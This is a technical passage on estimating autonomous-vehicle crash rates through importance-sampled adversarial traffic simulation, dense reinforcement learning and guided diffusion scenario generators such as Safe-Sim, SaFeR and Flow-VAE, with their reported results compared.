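A harmless manoeuvre scores zero, and so does one that nobody performs. The simulator adds up the scores for each vehicle and selects the vehicle with the highest total. If every total is zero, all the vehicles carry on as usual. Otherwise the selected vehicle draws its manoeuvre u, given the current state of the traffic s, from a mixture:

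q(u | s) = ε × p(u | s) + (1 − ε) × criticality(u) / total criticality

Here ε is the share of ordinary behaviour, for example 0.5. All other vehicles still follow p. Feng and colleagues altered only one vehicle at a time because most accidents involve very few vehicles. In 2018, crashes of one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of fatal injuries on American roads.

The second factor in the criticality score is hard to obtain, because the car under test is a black box and nobody knows in advance which manoeuvres will make it crash. The simulator therefore uses a surrogate, a simple driver model that stands in for the car, and calculates how likely the surrogate is to crash. A poor surrogate makes the test less efficient but in theory doesn't bias the estimate, because ε ensures that q gives a nonzero probability to every manoeuvre real drivers make.

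### How the weights multiply

Suppose cutting in is the only dangerous option at some moment, and real drivers do it there with a probability of one in 10,000. With ε at 0.5, the simulator raises that probability to about 0.5. A cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If the driver carries on normally, the weight is 0.9999 / 0.5, or about 2. As in SPAIS, the weight of a run is the product of the weights at each time step, but a manoeuvre has a weight of 1 if the simulator leaves its probability unchanged, so only the critical moments affect the product.

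| What happens before the crash | Calculation | Weight of the run |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-in | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Two critical moments pass normally, then a cut-in | 2 × 2 × 0.0002 | 0.0008 |
| The car avoids one cut-in and hits the next | 0.0002 × 0.0002 | 0.00000004 |

The simulations did produce crashes like the last one, in which the car changed lane to escape one vehicle cutting in and hit another.

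Altering a moment unrelated to the crash makes the estimate noisier. In this example, each such moment multiplies the weight by about 2 in half the runs and by nearly 0 in the other half. The estimate is still right on average, but the mean squared weight doubles, which roughly doubles the number of runs needed for a given precision. Altering ten irrelevant moments would multiply that number by about 1,024, cancelling a thousandfold saving.

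Feng and colleagues prove a general version of this result. One part of the variance depends on how far q is from the ideal proposal for the altered manoeuvres, and another shrinks if those manoeuvres largely determine whether a crash happens. Adding unaltered vehicles doesn't by itself increase the variance. The proof treats the altered manoeuvres as independent of the rest of the traffic, which is a considerable simplification.

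In the experiments, nearby vehicles made 350 to 380 manoeuvres per mile, and the simulator altered about six of them (1.5% to 1.7%). A 400-metre test therefore contained about 90 manoeuvres, of which one or two were altered on average. Altering all of them in the same way as in the example would have multiplied the number of runs needed by about 2⁹⁰, a 28-digit number.

### Crash rates for two simulated cars

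Feng and colleagues tested two simulated driverless cars. One followed standard rules for keeping its distance and changing lanes, and the other had learned to drive by reinforcement learning. The researchers ran 400-metre tests until the estimated crash rate was precise to within 30%.

| | Rule-based car | Car trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per crash | 513,000 | 1,540,000 |
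| Tests needed in ordinary traffic | 43.9 million | 141 million |
| Tests needed in adversarial traffic | 87,400 | 23,200 |
| Reduction | About 500 times | About 6,000 times |

American drivers average 479,000 miles between motorway crashes. For the second car, the change cut the computing time on 500 processor cores from about 65 hours to less than 20 seconds. The rule-based car came from the same family of models as the surrogate, which should have helped, but the reduction was larger for the other car.

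The second car crashed in 4.6% of tests in adversarial traffic. Its crash rate in ordinary traffic was about one in six million tests, so the unweighted figure was nearly 300,000 times too high.

A referee worried that the total crash rates might agree while the crashes differed, because adversarial drivers could cause kinds of accident that ordinary traffic doesn't. In response, Feng and colleagues added a comparison of five types of crash, such as the car running into the back of another vehicle or two vehicles moving into the same lane. After weighting, the rate of each type agreed with ordinary simulation to within the precision of the test. This is good evidence that the weights work, at least for a car that crashes often enough for ordinary simulation to check the result.

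### Dense reinforcement learning

A fixed ε becomes a problem on longer drives. At about six altered manoeuvres per mile, a 25-kilometre trip would contain about 90, and each could double the number of runs needed. The simulator could avoid most of this increase by setting the probability of a dangerous manoeuvre separately at each moment. If it gave the cut-in a probability of 0.001 when a crash was unlikely to result, the weight for carrying on normally would be about 1.001, and 90 such moments would increase the number of runs by less than 10%.

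In 2023, Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to choose this probability. At the end of each run the network receives a reward:

reward = −(1 if the car crashed, 0 if not) × w(network) × w(data)

Here w(network) is the weight the run would have under the network's current proposal, and w(data) is its weight under the proposal that generated the training runs. Maximising the average reward minimises the variance of the crash estimate. If the network's proposal makes some crash too rare, that crash gets a large weight and therefore a large penalty, so training makes the manoeuvres that lead to it more common.

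Ordinary reinforcement learning works poorly on this task because nearly every run ends without a crash and earns zero reward, and even in a run with a crash, most moments have nothing to do with it. Dense reinforcement learning removes the uncritical states, in which no available manoeuvre would change the chance of a crash, and links each remaining state directly to the next critical one. Mcity, the university's test facility, says the method "strips away nonsafety-critical information", such as long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected.

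These states add noise to the training signal but contribute nothing to it on average, so removing them leaves the average unchanged. Feng and colleagues prove that if critical and uncritical states are equally noisy, removing the uncritical ones reduces the signal's variance at least in proportion to the share of states removed. They argue that this condition holds early in training. In a trial where the only aim was to make the car crash, the method discarded 80.5% of runs entirely and 99.3% of all time steps. The network learned to cause crashes, for example by surrounding the car with three vehicles, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the full data made no progress.

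The researchers generated all the training runs with a fixed proposal, which gave the dangerous manoeuvre a 1% probability at each critical moment. They chose this after trying to let the network generate its own runs, which led to test traffic that underestimated the crash rate. A network trained on its own runs can stop producing a kind of crash and then never receive the penalty for missing it.

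On a two-lane motorway, estimating the crash rate with a precision of 30% took about 91,000 tests in the trained traffic. In ordinary traffic it took 190 million, about 2,100 times as many. Across seven motorway set-ups, with trips of 400 metres to 25 kilometres, this ratio ranged from 940 to 2,300. At a simulated version of a busy German roundabout, it was about 2,400.

### A real car in virtual traffic

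Feng and colleagues then tested a real car in this traffic, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on a motorway test track and on the streets of Mcity. The other vehicles existed only in a simulator, which exchanged positions with the car by radio. A crash meant that the car's position overlapped with another vehicle's in the simulator, with no physical collision.

The crash estimates reached the required precision after 156 tests on the motorway track and 117 at Mcity. Ordinary traffic would have required 25 million and 21 million tests, more than 100,000 times as many. The upper figure in the paper's headline claim, that testing is between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster, comes from this comparison.

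A figure of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 is a better guide than the upper figure to what the method achieves with the more realistic traffic model. Even the accelerated method would have required about 10,000 laps with that model, too many for a university group, so the researchers used a simplified one for the track tests. This changed p(x), so the track estimates describe the car's crash rate in the simplified traffic.

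### When the surrogate drives differently

Although ε rules out bias in theory, a bad surrogate can still make the estimated crash rate wrong in practice. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Dense Reinforcement Learning*, using a scenario in which a car overtakes two others and the rear of the two may pull out in front of it. When the surrogate was more cautious than the car under test, the estimate did not converge to the crash rate found in ordinary traffic.

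A cautious surrogate avoids some situations in which a bolder car would crash. The simulator then treats those situations as harmless and doesn't make the other drivers adversarial, so the crashes occur only as often as they would in ordinary traffic. Most tests will miss these crashes, as they would the rarely generated pedestrian on an unlit road in the first section, and will therefore underestimate the crash rate.

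Yang and colleagues dealt with this by combining three surrogates with normal, aggressive and cautious driving styles. With equal shares, the combination gave the right crash rate for all three cars they tested, using 27 to 36 times fewer tests than testing in ordinary traffic. They then adjusted the shares to suit each car. In 35,000 to 49,000 preliminary tests, an algorithm focused on situations where the car's behaviour differed most from the surrogates' and estimated how likely the car was to crash in each. It then chose the mixture that best fitted these estimates. One of the cars was identical to a surrogate, and the algorithm correctly gave that surrogate a share of 95%.

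The adjustment reduced the number of tests by a further 22% to 38%. It can work only if at least one surrogate fails in each situation where the tested car fails. A tester without access to a commercial car's internal workings can make this more likely by using varied surrogates, but cannot confirm it.

### Autoware.Universe at Mcity

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) used the method as part of a proposed independent safety assessment. They applied it to Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, in a simulated copy of Mcity.

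The first part resembles a human driving test. It has 14 scenarios, which together represent 71.5% of the crashes in comparable urban driving. Each scenario has 33 to 84 cases with different speeds and distances. Liu and colleagues left out cases that required almost no reaction and those that demanded harder braking than any they had recorded from human drivers. They ran each case three times, and a single collision meant failing the whole scenario. Autoware.Universe passed 6 of the 14. The table shows some of the results.

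| Scenario | Cases without a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oncoming vehicle drifts into the car's lane | 0 of 51 | Fail |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crossing | 7 of 33 | Fail |
| Another vehicle enters a roundabout the car is on | 19 of 74 | Fail |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 32 of 46 | Fail |
| Pedestrian uses a crossing | 50 of 50 | Pass |
| Car follows another vehicle | 40 of 40 | Pass |

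The software failed in some easy cases. In one that the researchers classed as low risk, a pedestrian was 14.7 metres away at the start, but the software braked late and gently and hit the pedestrian. Across all 14 scenarios, it avoided a collision in 499 of 723 cases, though the researchers deliberately included more high-risk cases than a driver would meet.

For the second part, the software drove about 3,500 laps of Mcity in adversarial traffic. The simulator multiplied the probability of each dangerous manoeuvre by 3,000, up to a limit of 10% at intersections and 1% elsewhere. After weighting, the crash rate was 0.00301 per mile, or one crash every 332 miles. Human drivers in Michigan crash 3.00 times per million miles, about 1,000 times less often.

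The laps also exposed faults that the fixed scenarios had not. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular angle, the software planned a new path and then stopped permanently. Liu and colleagues reported this to the developers, who fixed it. On another lap, the car stopped in the middle of an intersection to let through a vehicle that was facing a red light. It did so because the software ignored traffic lights when predicting what others would do.

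The crash rate covers only part of the driving system. The researchers gave the software the exact positions of all other road users, so it could not crash by failing to see one. They also excluded laps on which it got stuck. However, the test counted every collision, while official crash records omit many minor ones and so understate the human crash rate.

None of this changes the conclusion that the software was much more dangerous than a human driver, since the errors would have to combine to a factor of several hundred to do so. But a system this unsafe hardly needs importance sampling, because ordinary simulation would produce about 30 crashes in 10,000 miles, enough to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. The method is most useful for cars that crash about as rarely as people do, and for those cars a twofold error in the traffic model could change whether they appear safer or more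 dangerous than a human driver.

### How well the simulated traffic matches real traffic

In the 2023 paper, Feng and colleagues define "unbiased" to mean that their estimate has the same expected value as one from the ordinary simulated traffic. Agreement between the two estimates therefore confirms that the weights correctly offset the added adversarial behaviour. It doesn't show whether the ordinary simulated traffic resembles traffic on a real road.

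Another referee of the 2021 paper raised this point, arguing that simulations tend to be highly biased compared with the real world and that no real-world experiment supported the claim of unbiasedness. The researchers agreed that all their experiments were simulations and said they hoped to use a test track in future. The 2023 track tests only partly answer the objection. They replaced a simulated car with a real one, which removes errors in the model of the car, but the other drivers were still simulated.

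The match with recorded speeds and gaps is evidence about common events, but the recordings contain very little about crashes. At ten readings a second and normal motorway speeds, 186 million data points come to roughly 350,000 miles of driving, less than the average distance between two human crashes. The simulated crashes therefore come from new combinations of ordinary manoeuvres, and how often these occur depends on the model's assumptions.

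Some of those assumptions are doubtful. Each simulated driver makes an independent choice every second, based on the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. A real driver looking at a phone may fail to react for several seconds, but in the model this would be a series of separate coincidences. The hardest braking the model allows is about half of what a car can achieve on a dry road, so no simulated driver makes a full emergency stop. Similarly, no simulated pilot in the ACAS X study ignored an advisory altogether.

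The traffic in the Autoware assessment came from a different model, which simulates inattention directly. Its drivers follow standard rules, but at every step they have a small chance of overlooking other vehicles, signals or signs for a while. This traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records for 2016 to 2021. Its mix of crash types and locations was close to Ann Arbor's. Liu and colleagues say these results confirm that the simulation is realistic.

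However, the researchers had set the probabilities of human error using the same Michigan crash data. The agreement shows that the model can reproduce those statistics, which not every model could, but it is not an independent test. Predicting crash rates in another city or in later years, without readjusting the model, would be a stronger test. Even then, the data would describe crashes between human drivers, who may behave differently around a driverless car. Neither the 2023 paper nor the Autoware assessment compares a predicted crash rate with the same car's record on public roads.

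### Choosing test cases from recorded driving

Another approach is to take the test cases from recordings, which reduces the need for a model of how often each situation arises. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents Kernel Test Case Sampling, a method for selecting a small set of cases that is representative of real driving and also covers the high-risk situations that a small random sample would almost certainly miss.

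The cases came from a database of 33 million miles of everyday American driving. According to Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver's test for automated vehicles*, the team drew about 300,000 segments, covering 31,000 miles, and weighted safety-critical situations differently from routine driving. Some such adjustment is unavoidable because, at Michigan's crash rate, 31,000 miles of randomly chosen driving would contain about a tenth of a crash on average. The researchers found that they could use a small, well-chosen set of cases to measure a system's performance reliably and compare it with human drivers' performance in the same situations.

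This comparison also avoids a weakness of early road data. Feng Guo, one of the study's authors, told Virginia Tech that companies choose safe environments for their first deployments, so a good record there may partly reflect easy roads. But recorded cases include only situations that some driver in the study met, a limit that simulated traffic does not have. The researchers suggest that future work could use generative models to create rare or unseen scenarios.

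## Dangerous traffic from guided diffusion models

The Michigan researchers could weight their crashes because they had counted how often real drivers choose each manoeuvre. A neural network trained on recorded traffic can capture subtler behaviour, such as two drivers negotiating a merge over several seconds, but rarely provides a table of probabilities. Researchers who use such networks to generate dangerous traffic have mostly tried to make the crashes believable, and have paid little attention to how often they would happen.

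*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) presented STRIVE, an early system of this kind. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each vehicle's movements into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and converts codes back into movements. Starting from a recorded scene, an optimiser adjusts the other vehicles' codes until one of them hits the car under test. A penalty discourages codes that are unlikely in ordinary traffic. The recordings contained no collisions, and a strong penalty made it hard for any vehicle to reach the car, so STRIVE relaxes the penalty for whichever vehicle is closest to hitting it. The search therefore gives little weight to how likely the colliding vehicle's manoeuvre is, whereas adaptive stress testing uses likelihood to determine which failure to return. A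 second optimisation looks for a path on which the car would have avoided the collision, to identify scenes where no such path exists.

### One step of Safe-Sim

In 2024, Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues, in *Safe-Sim*, used a guided diffusion model instead of STRIVE's search. The tested car follows its own planning software, and the diffusion model drives everyone else. One of the other vehicles is the adversary, which tries to hit the car. Every half second of simulated time, the adversary gets a new plan as follows:

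1. The network receives a map of the surroundings and the recent movements of nearby vehicles.
2. The program starts from a noisy plan, which is a sequence of accelerations and turning rates.
3. At each of up to 100 denoising steps, the network predicts the clean plan, and a simple model of vehicle motion converts it into positions.
4. The program calculates an objective, J, for the predicted plan and shifts the plan in the direction that raises J fastest.
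5. After producing several candidate plans, it keeps the one that scores best.
6. The adversary carries out the first part of this plan, the tested car responds, and every vehicle plans again.

If higher values of J are better, the shift in step 4 is

guided plan = predicted plan + α × Σₖ × ∇J

where ∇J is the gradient of J, α sets the strength of the guidance, and Σₖ is the variance of the noise at step k. The objective combines the tester's wish for a crash with terms that keep the traffic orderly:

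J = ρ × (collision terms) − (penalty for leaving the route) − (penalty for crowding other vehicles)

The main collision term is the negative of the distance between the adversary and the car, summed over the plan. Two more terms control the relative speed and the time to collision, which is how soon the vehicles would meet if neither changed velocity. Raising the weight on time to collision makes the adversary more aggressive, because this term favours fast approaches from angles that are hard to escape. For ordinary vehicles ρ is zero, so only the two penalties apply.

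Chang and colleagues control the type of collision with a method they call partial diffusion. A rule-based program finds where the two vehicles' lanes cross and sketches a path likely to produce the chosen type of collision, such as a side impact. The simulator adds noise to this sketch and starts denoising from there instead of from pure noise. The amount of noise determines how much the model changes the sketch, from minor corrections at low noise to an almost entirely new path at high noise. In repeated runs of the same scenes, partial diffusion raised the variance of the collision point from 1.62 to 5.44 and the collision rate from 24% to 29%.

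Safe-Sim caused collisions in 43% of scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of 5.5 hours of driving, when the tested car used a rule-based planner. STRIVE caused collisions in 36%. On scenes from nuPlan, a larger collection, Safe-Sim's collision rate was 80%. In a comparison of five planners, its rate ranged from 16% to 49%. The tested cars also hit vehicles other than the adversary in 19% to 58% of the scenes in that comparison, so either the planners were poor or the other traffic, which was meant to be ordinary, was unusually hard to drive in.

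### The distribution that guidance aims for

A tester who uses guidance wants J to be high but also wants the traffic to stay close to the deployment distribution, p(x). The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p), measures how far a proposal q has moved from p. It is the average of log(q/p) over samples from q, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If λ expresses how much the tester values J, the best q is the one that maximises

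λ × E_q[J(x)] − KL(q‖p)

where E_q means the average over samples from q. Combining the two terms into one average gives

E_q[log(p(x) exp(λJ(x)) / q(x))] = log Z − KL(q‖q*)

with

q*(x) = p(x) exp(λJ(x)) / Z and Z = E_p[exp(λJ(x))]

Z doesn't depend on q, so the maximum occurs when the last divergence is zero, which means q = q*. Under this target distribution, raising a scene's J by one multiplies its relative frequency by e^λ, and anything impossible under p remains impossible. The importance weight is p(x)/q*(x) = Z exp(−λJ(x)).

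Suppose a situation is a single number x, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and the system fails when x is above 4. The true failure probability is 0.003%. Let J(x) = x and λ = 3. The target is then another bell curve, N(3,1), and about 16% of its samples fail. Here Z = exp(4.5), so each sample has the weight

w(x) = exp(−3x + 4.5)

A failure at x = 4 has a weight of about 0.00055, and one at x = 5 about 0.00003. The average weight among failures is 0.0002. Multiplying this by 16%, the share of steered samples that fail, gives the true failure rate of 0.003%. Estimating that rate to within a relative error of 10% takes about 930 steered samples, or 3.2 million plain ones.

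Steering harder produces more failures but not necessarily a better estimate. With λ = 6, the target is N(6,1) and 98% of samples fail, but reaching the same precision takes about 3,200 samples because most of them lie near 6, while nearly all real failures lie just above 4.

### Why guided samples miss the target, and how particles can correct them

Guidance would draw from q* if each denoising step used the right gradient. For a noisy plan xₖ, that is the gradient of

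log E[exp(λJ(x₀)) | xₖ]

an average over all the clean plans x₀ that xₖ might become. Calculating this average at every step would be far too slow, so Safe-Sim evaluates J only at the network's single prediction, which is roughly the mean of those plans. Suppose a noisy plan could equally well become one that passes two metres to the left of the tested car or two metres to the right. The mean goes straight through the car. Its J is excellent, so guidance has little reason to change it, although neither real outcome is a collision.

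Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) accordingly write the guided step with an approximation sign in *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation*. Safe-Sim departs further from q* by keeping the best of several candidates and starting from hand-made sketches.

In the one-dimensional example, guidance is exact when the denoising steps are small enough, because p is a bell curve and J is a straight line. But if a less accurate sampler produced N(2.5,1) while the tester still used the weights for N(3,1), the estimate would converge to 0.0015%, half the true value, and the samples' weights might not reveal the error.

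Particle methods, also called sequential Monte Carlo, can correct the approximation. The program denoises a population of, say, 1,000 scenes side by side and keeps a running weight for each. At each step it multiplies the weight by

[p(xₖ₋₁ | xₖ) / q(xₖ₋₁ | xₖ)] × [hₖ₋₁(xₖ₋₁) / hₖ(xₖ)]

The first ratio compares the probability of the step without guidance and with it. Both probabilities usually come from bell curves, so the ratio is easy to calculate. In the second ratio, hₖ estimates the average that was too slow to compute, usually by taking exp(λJ) at the predicted clean plan. When the program multiplies the second ratios from all the steps, the estimates cancel and leave only the exact value of exp(λJ) for the finished scene, provided that each particle starts with a weight of h at the first noise level. Poor estimates therefore waste particles but don't change what the method converges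 to.

From time to time the program copies particles with large weights and drops those with small ones. A particle with three times the average weight leaves about three copies, and one with a tenth of the average survives about one time in ten. As the number of particles grows, their distribution converges to q*, and the running weights also give an estimate of Z. Subedi and colleagues used a method of this kind to estimate rare climate events in a diffusion model.

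Using particles in traffic would be much harder. In a ten-second scene, Safe-Sim makes 20 plans for every vehicle, each with up to 100 denoising steps, and it guides the ordinary vehicles as well as the adversary. The Michigan simulator kept its weights manageable by altering fewer than 2% of manoeuvres, but Safe-Sim alters all of them, so a few scenes could soon hold nearly all the weight. It would also be slow. At Safe-Sim's average of about 105 seconds per nuScenes scene, 1,000 particles run one after another would take 29 hours.

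### Other objectives, and objectives written by a language model

*DiffScene* (Xu, Petiushko and colleagues, 2025) guides a diffusion model with three objectives. The first rewards closeness to the tested car and adds a bonus for a collision. The second rewards the adversary for keeping the car from finishing its route, so it can also expose a car that stops permanently. The third keeps the adversary near a normal driving speed. Because a collision either happens or doesn't, it provides no gradient to follow. A second network therefore learns to predict the combined objective from the trajectory.

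Xu and colleagues tested three driving algorithms in the simulator CARLA, on situations such as a vehicle running a red light, with 100 scenes for each generation method. They report that their method produced more dangerous and more realistic scenes than six earlier methods, with realism judged by five measures of distance from ordinary driving. They also found a trade-off between danger and naturalness, which the tester controls through the number of guidance updates at each denoising step. In Safe-Sim's comparison on nuScenes, a re-implementation of DiffScene caused collisions in only 18% of scenes, although a competitor's re-implementation may perform worse than the original.

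*LD-Scene* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) lets the tester describe the crash in words. A language model, GPT-4o, classifies a request, such as one for an aggressive overtaking collision, as weak, medium or strong. It then sets the weights of the objective within a range for that level (0 to 1, 1 to 10 or 10 to 100) and completes a Python template that calculates the objective. If the code fails a test run, the model gets a second prompt to repair it. The objective then guides a diffusion model that works on latent codes from STRIVE's autoencoder.

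| nuScenes, rule-based planner | LD-Scene | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary hits the tested car | 40.8% | 22.7% |
| Adversary leaves the road | 12.5% | 18.9% |
| Adversary hits another vehicle | 4.9% | 0.9% |

Without guidance, LD-Scene's model produced collisions between the chosen adversary and the car in 1.3% of scenes, so guidance increased them about thirtyfold. The language model mostly adds convenience, since *Safety-Critical Traffic Simulation with Guided Latent Diffusion Model* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reached 38.2% on the same benchmark with a hand-written objective and a check that accelerations were physically feasible.

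In *AnchorDrive*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise LD-Scene because some interactions are hard to express as a formula. In their alternative, a language model first drives both vehicles through the requested crash. A diffusion model then generates smoother trajectories that pass through a few key points from the first version.

### Collisions that the tested car could not avoid

If a lorry swerves into a car from half a metre away, the crash reveals almost nothing about the car's software. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the tested car was not at fault in some of Safe-Sim's collisions. When a generator is scored by collision rate, producing more such collisions improves its score.

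*SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to exclude unavoidable crashes during generation. Its traffic model works like a language model rather than a diffusion model, choosing each vehicle's next action from a vocabulary of 3,969 combinations of acceleration and turning rate. For the adversary, SaFeR limits the choice to the 20 most probable actions and selects the one that brings the adversary closest to the tested car while still leaving that car a way to escape.

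To decide whether escape is possible, a second network estimates

V(s) = min over ways of driving, of the max over future times t, of h(sₜ)

where s is the current state and h is −1 while the vehicles are a safe distance apart and 16 once they are closer. If V is zero or less, at least one way of driving keeps the car safe throughout. The researchers trained this network on 300,000 simulated interactions. If every available action would make a crash inevitable, SaFeR chooses the one with the lowest V.

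The evaluation uses Waymo's public driving data and has two stages. The first measures how often the adversary hits the tested car when that car replays its recorded path without reacting. The second measures how often a planner that can react avoids being hit in the same scenes.

| Generator | Collision if the car does not react | Planner escapes when it can react |
|---|---|---|
| SaFeR | 76% | 87% |
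| SaFeR without the escape condition | 83% | 53% |
| Safe-Sim | 62% | 55% |
| ADV-BMT, an earlier generator | 92% | 32% |

With the escape condition, SaFeR produced only slightly fewer collisions and many more solvable scenes. An escape proves that a crash was avoidable, but a crash in the second stage could mean either that the scene was impossible or that the planner drove badly. The score would also be 100% for a set of scenes in which the planner always escaped, even though that set would reveal no faults in the planner.

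A collision can also be avoidable without being the tested car's fault. A car that another driver hits at a junction may have had right of way and still have had time to brake. *VLM as Strategist* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts at-fault collisions separately. Its system uses a model that processes both images and text to choose the adversary and its manoeuvre, based on a list of common accidents drawn from American crash statistics. Across four driving algorithms, the average at-fault collision rate was about 4.2 times that in the original recorded scenes. The at-fault rate is better evidence of faults in the software than a raw collision rate, because an adversary that rams the car should not increase the at-fault rate.

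Official records of real crashes include some that were unavoidable. A tester who leaves such crashes out of a simulation used to estimate a crash rate has to leave them out of the human benchmark too.

### Learning from recorded near misses

*Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses no collision objective, because real drivers seldom try to hit anyone. The researchers, at the self-driving company Waabi, searched driving logs and found about 500 real scenes with abrupt cut-ins, hard braking or similar events. They added about 10,000 simulated scenes in which a programmed vehicle cuts in or brakes, and a similar number of recorded snippets of driving.

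The researchers first trained an autoencoder on all of this, so that it learned normal driving as well as dangerous driving. They then trained a second network, a flow model, to move latent codes from where ordinary scenes lie to where dangerous ones do. If Z₀ is an ordinary code and Z₁ a dangerous one, the network sees points on the straight line between them,

Zₜ = t × Z₁ + (1 − t) × Z₀

and learns to predict the direction Z₁ − Z₀. To generate a scene, the program starts from an ordinary code and follows the predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1. Stopping halfway gives a milder scene, and a label also lets the tester request different levels of danger.

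None of the real scenes contained a collision, so Gong and colleagues aimed to produce near misses, in which the time to collision falls below three seconds. They kept a fifth of the real dangerous scenes out of training and compared the methods on those.

| | Flow-VAE | STRIVE | Autoencoder alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a near miss | 45.8% | 30.2% | 22.9% |
| Vehicles that collide | 1.6% | 7.0% | 0.7% |
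| Difference from real speeds | 0.262 | 0.277 | 0.245 |
| Difference from real accelerations | 0.131 | 0.151 | 0.101 |

With only about 100 test scenes, each near-miss percentage has a standard error of around five points, so the size of Flow-VAE's lead is uncertain. Training on simulated scenes helped, even though the traffic behaviour in them was crude. In a separate experiment, the flow model produced near misses in 58% of tests when trained on 40% real and 60% simulated scenes, compared with 35% when trained on real scenes alone and 40% when trained on simulated scenes alone.

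### What happens to realism as steering gets stronger

These systems measure realism in different ways, which makes their scores hard to compare.

| System | Main evidence of realism | Treatment of unavoidable crashes |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | Likelihood under the traffic model, relaxed for the adversary | Searches for an escape path afterwards |
| Safe-Sim | Accelerations and jerk compared with recordings; vehicles leaving the road | No filter |
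| DiffScene | Five distances from ordinary driving | No term in the objective |
| LD-Scene | Vehicles leaving the road or hitting each other; accelerations | No term in the objective |
| SaFeR | Speeds and accelerations compared with recordings | Excludes them during generation where it can |
| Flow-VAE | Speeds, accelerations and jerk compared with real dangerous scenes | Aims for near misses |

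Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Safe-Sim compares histograms with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the bars of one histogram must move to turn it into the other. SaFeR and Flow-VAE use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they overlap less. SaFeR's unsteered traffic model scored 0.773 on Waymo's benchmark for simulated traffic, slightly higher than a diffusion model's 0.764. The benchmark combines measures of vehicles' motion, their interactions and their use of the road. These scores are for ordinary traffic, before SaFeR makes any vehicle adversarial.

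Several experiments varied the steering strength within one system, which allows a fairer comparison. In the table, a higher distance or divergence means less realistic traffic.

| Change | Collisions | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-Sim: weight on time to collision from 0 to 2 | 48% to 61% | Distance from recordings 0.76 to 0.81 |
| Safe-Sim: realism penalties removed | 24% to 54% | Adversary off the road 14% to 23% |
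| LD-Scene: weak to medium | 31% to 41% | Adversary off the road 10.8% to 12.5% |
| LD-Scene: medium to strong | 41% to 39% | Adversary off the road 12.5% to 14.5% |
| SaFeR: 10 to 20 permitted actions | 20% to 76% | Divergence of speeds 0.153 to 0.161 |
| SaFeR: 20 to 100 permitted actions | 76% to 81% | Divergence of speeds 0.161 to 0.517 |

Stronger steering made the traffic less realistic in every case, but the size of the loss varied greatly. Raising the number of permitted actions in SaFeR from 10 to 20 produced most of the gain in collisions with almost no loss of realism. Raising it further made the traffic much less realistic and added very few collisions. LD-Scene's strongest setting increased off-road driving but not collisions. Testers can try several strengths to look for the point where stronger steering stops adding many collisions, which is more informative than reporting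 one setting.

Flow-VAE is an exception because it steers generation towards recorded dangerous trajectories. The further the flow moved from ordinary latent codes towards dangerous ones, the closer the generated trajectories came, on average, to the real dangerous ones.

The measures can miss obvious problems. When Chang and colleagues removed Safe-Sim's realism penalties, the adversary left the road far more often, but the distance from recorded accelerations and jerk stayed at 0.58. A car can leave the road without unusual acceleration or jerk. The autoencoder alone also matched the speeds and accelerations in real dangerous scenes better than Flow-VAE did, but produced half as many near misses. Most vehicles in a dangerous scene are driving normally, so they probably dominate these averages.

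*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) warns that diffusion models can produce scenes that look plausible but have inconsistent dynamics, and recommends physical constraints or filters. Several of these systems already use a model of vehicle motion to convert actions into positions, which prevents cars from sliding sideways, but the simulated drivers can still behave in ways no human would.

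### From generated crashes to a crash rate

Safe-Sim, SaFeR and Flow-VAE report no importance weights, and the sampling procedures in DiffScene and LD-Scene don't produce any. Safe-Sim's unweighted collision rate for the same rule-based planner was 43% in one experiment and 34% in another.

SaFeR's traffic model would make weights easier to calculate, because it gives a probability for every action. But SaFeR always picks the best of the 20 permitted actions, so every other action has zero probability under q, and the weighted estimate would miss any crash that depended on one of those actions. A version that sampled from all 3,969 actions, with known probabilities that favoured dangerous ones, could use the Michigan method directly.

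As in the example of pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vans, a tester using Flow-VAE wouldn't need individual weights if they knew how often dangerous scenes like those it generates occur in real driving. But Gong and colleagues don't say how much driving their 500 real scenes came from. They also chose their mix of real and simulated scenes to improve the results on near misses and realism, so cut-ins and hard braking may not appear in the same proportions as in real driving.

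Even perfect weights would only recover the crash rate in the unsteered model's traffic. Without guidance, the chosen vehicle in LD-Scene hit the tested car in 1.3% of scenes. The recorded scenes last 20 seconds, so this is more than one crash per half hour of driving on average, whereas human drivers in Michigan average about 330,000 miles between crashes. The simple planner and the choice of scenes with a suitable vehicle nearby may explain part of the difference. But the traffic model was trained on part of a 5.5-hour collection, far too little driving to show how often people crash.

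## Waymo's simulated world and its 2026 recalls

The traffic generators in the previous section produce the positions and speeds of vehicles. Tests that use them bypass the software that detects objects, so they cannot reveal, for example, that a car fails to detect a traffic cone at dusk. A world model is a generative model that predicts what sensors would observe next, given the actions taken. Testers can connect one to a car's complete driving software, from camera input to steering.

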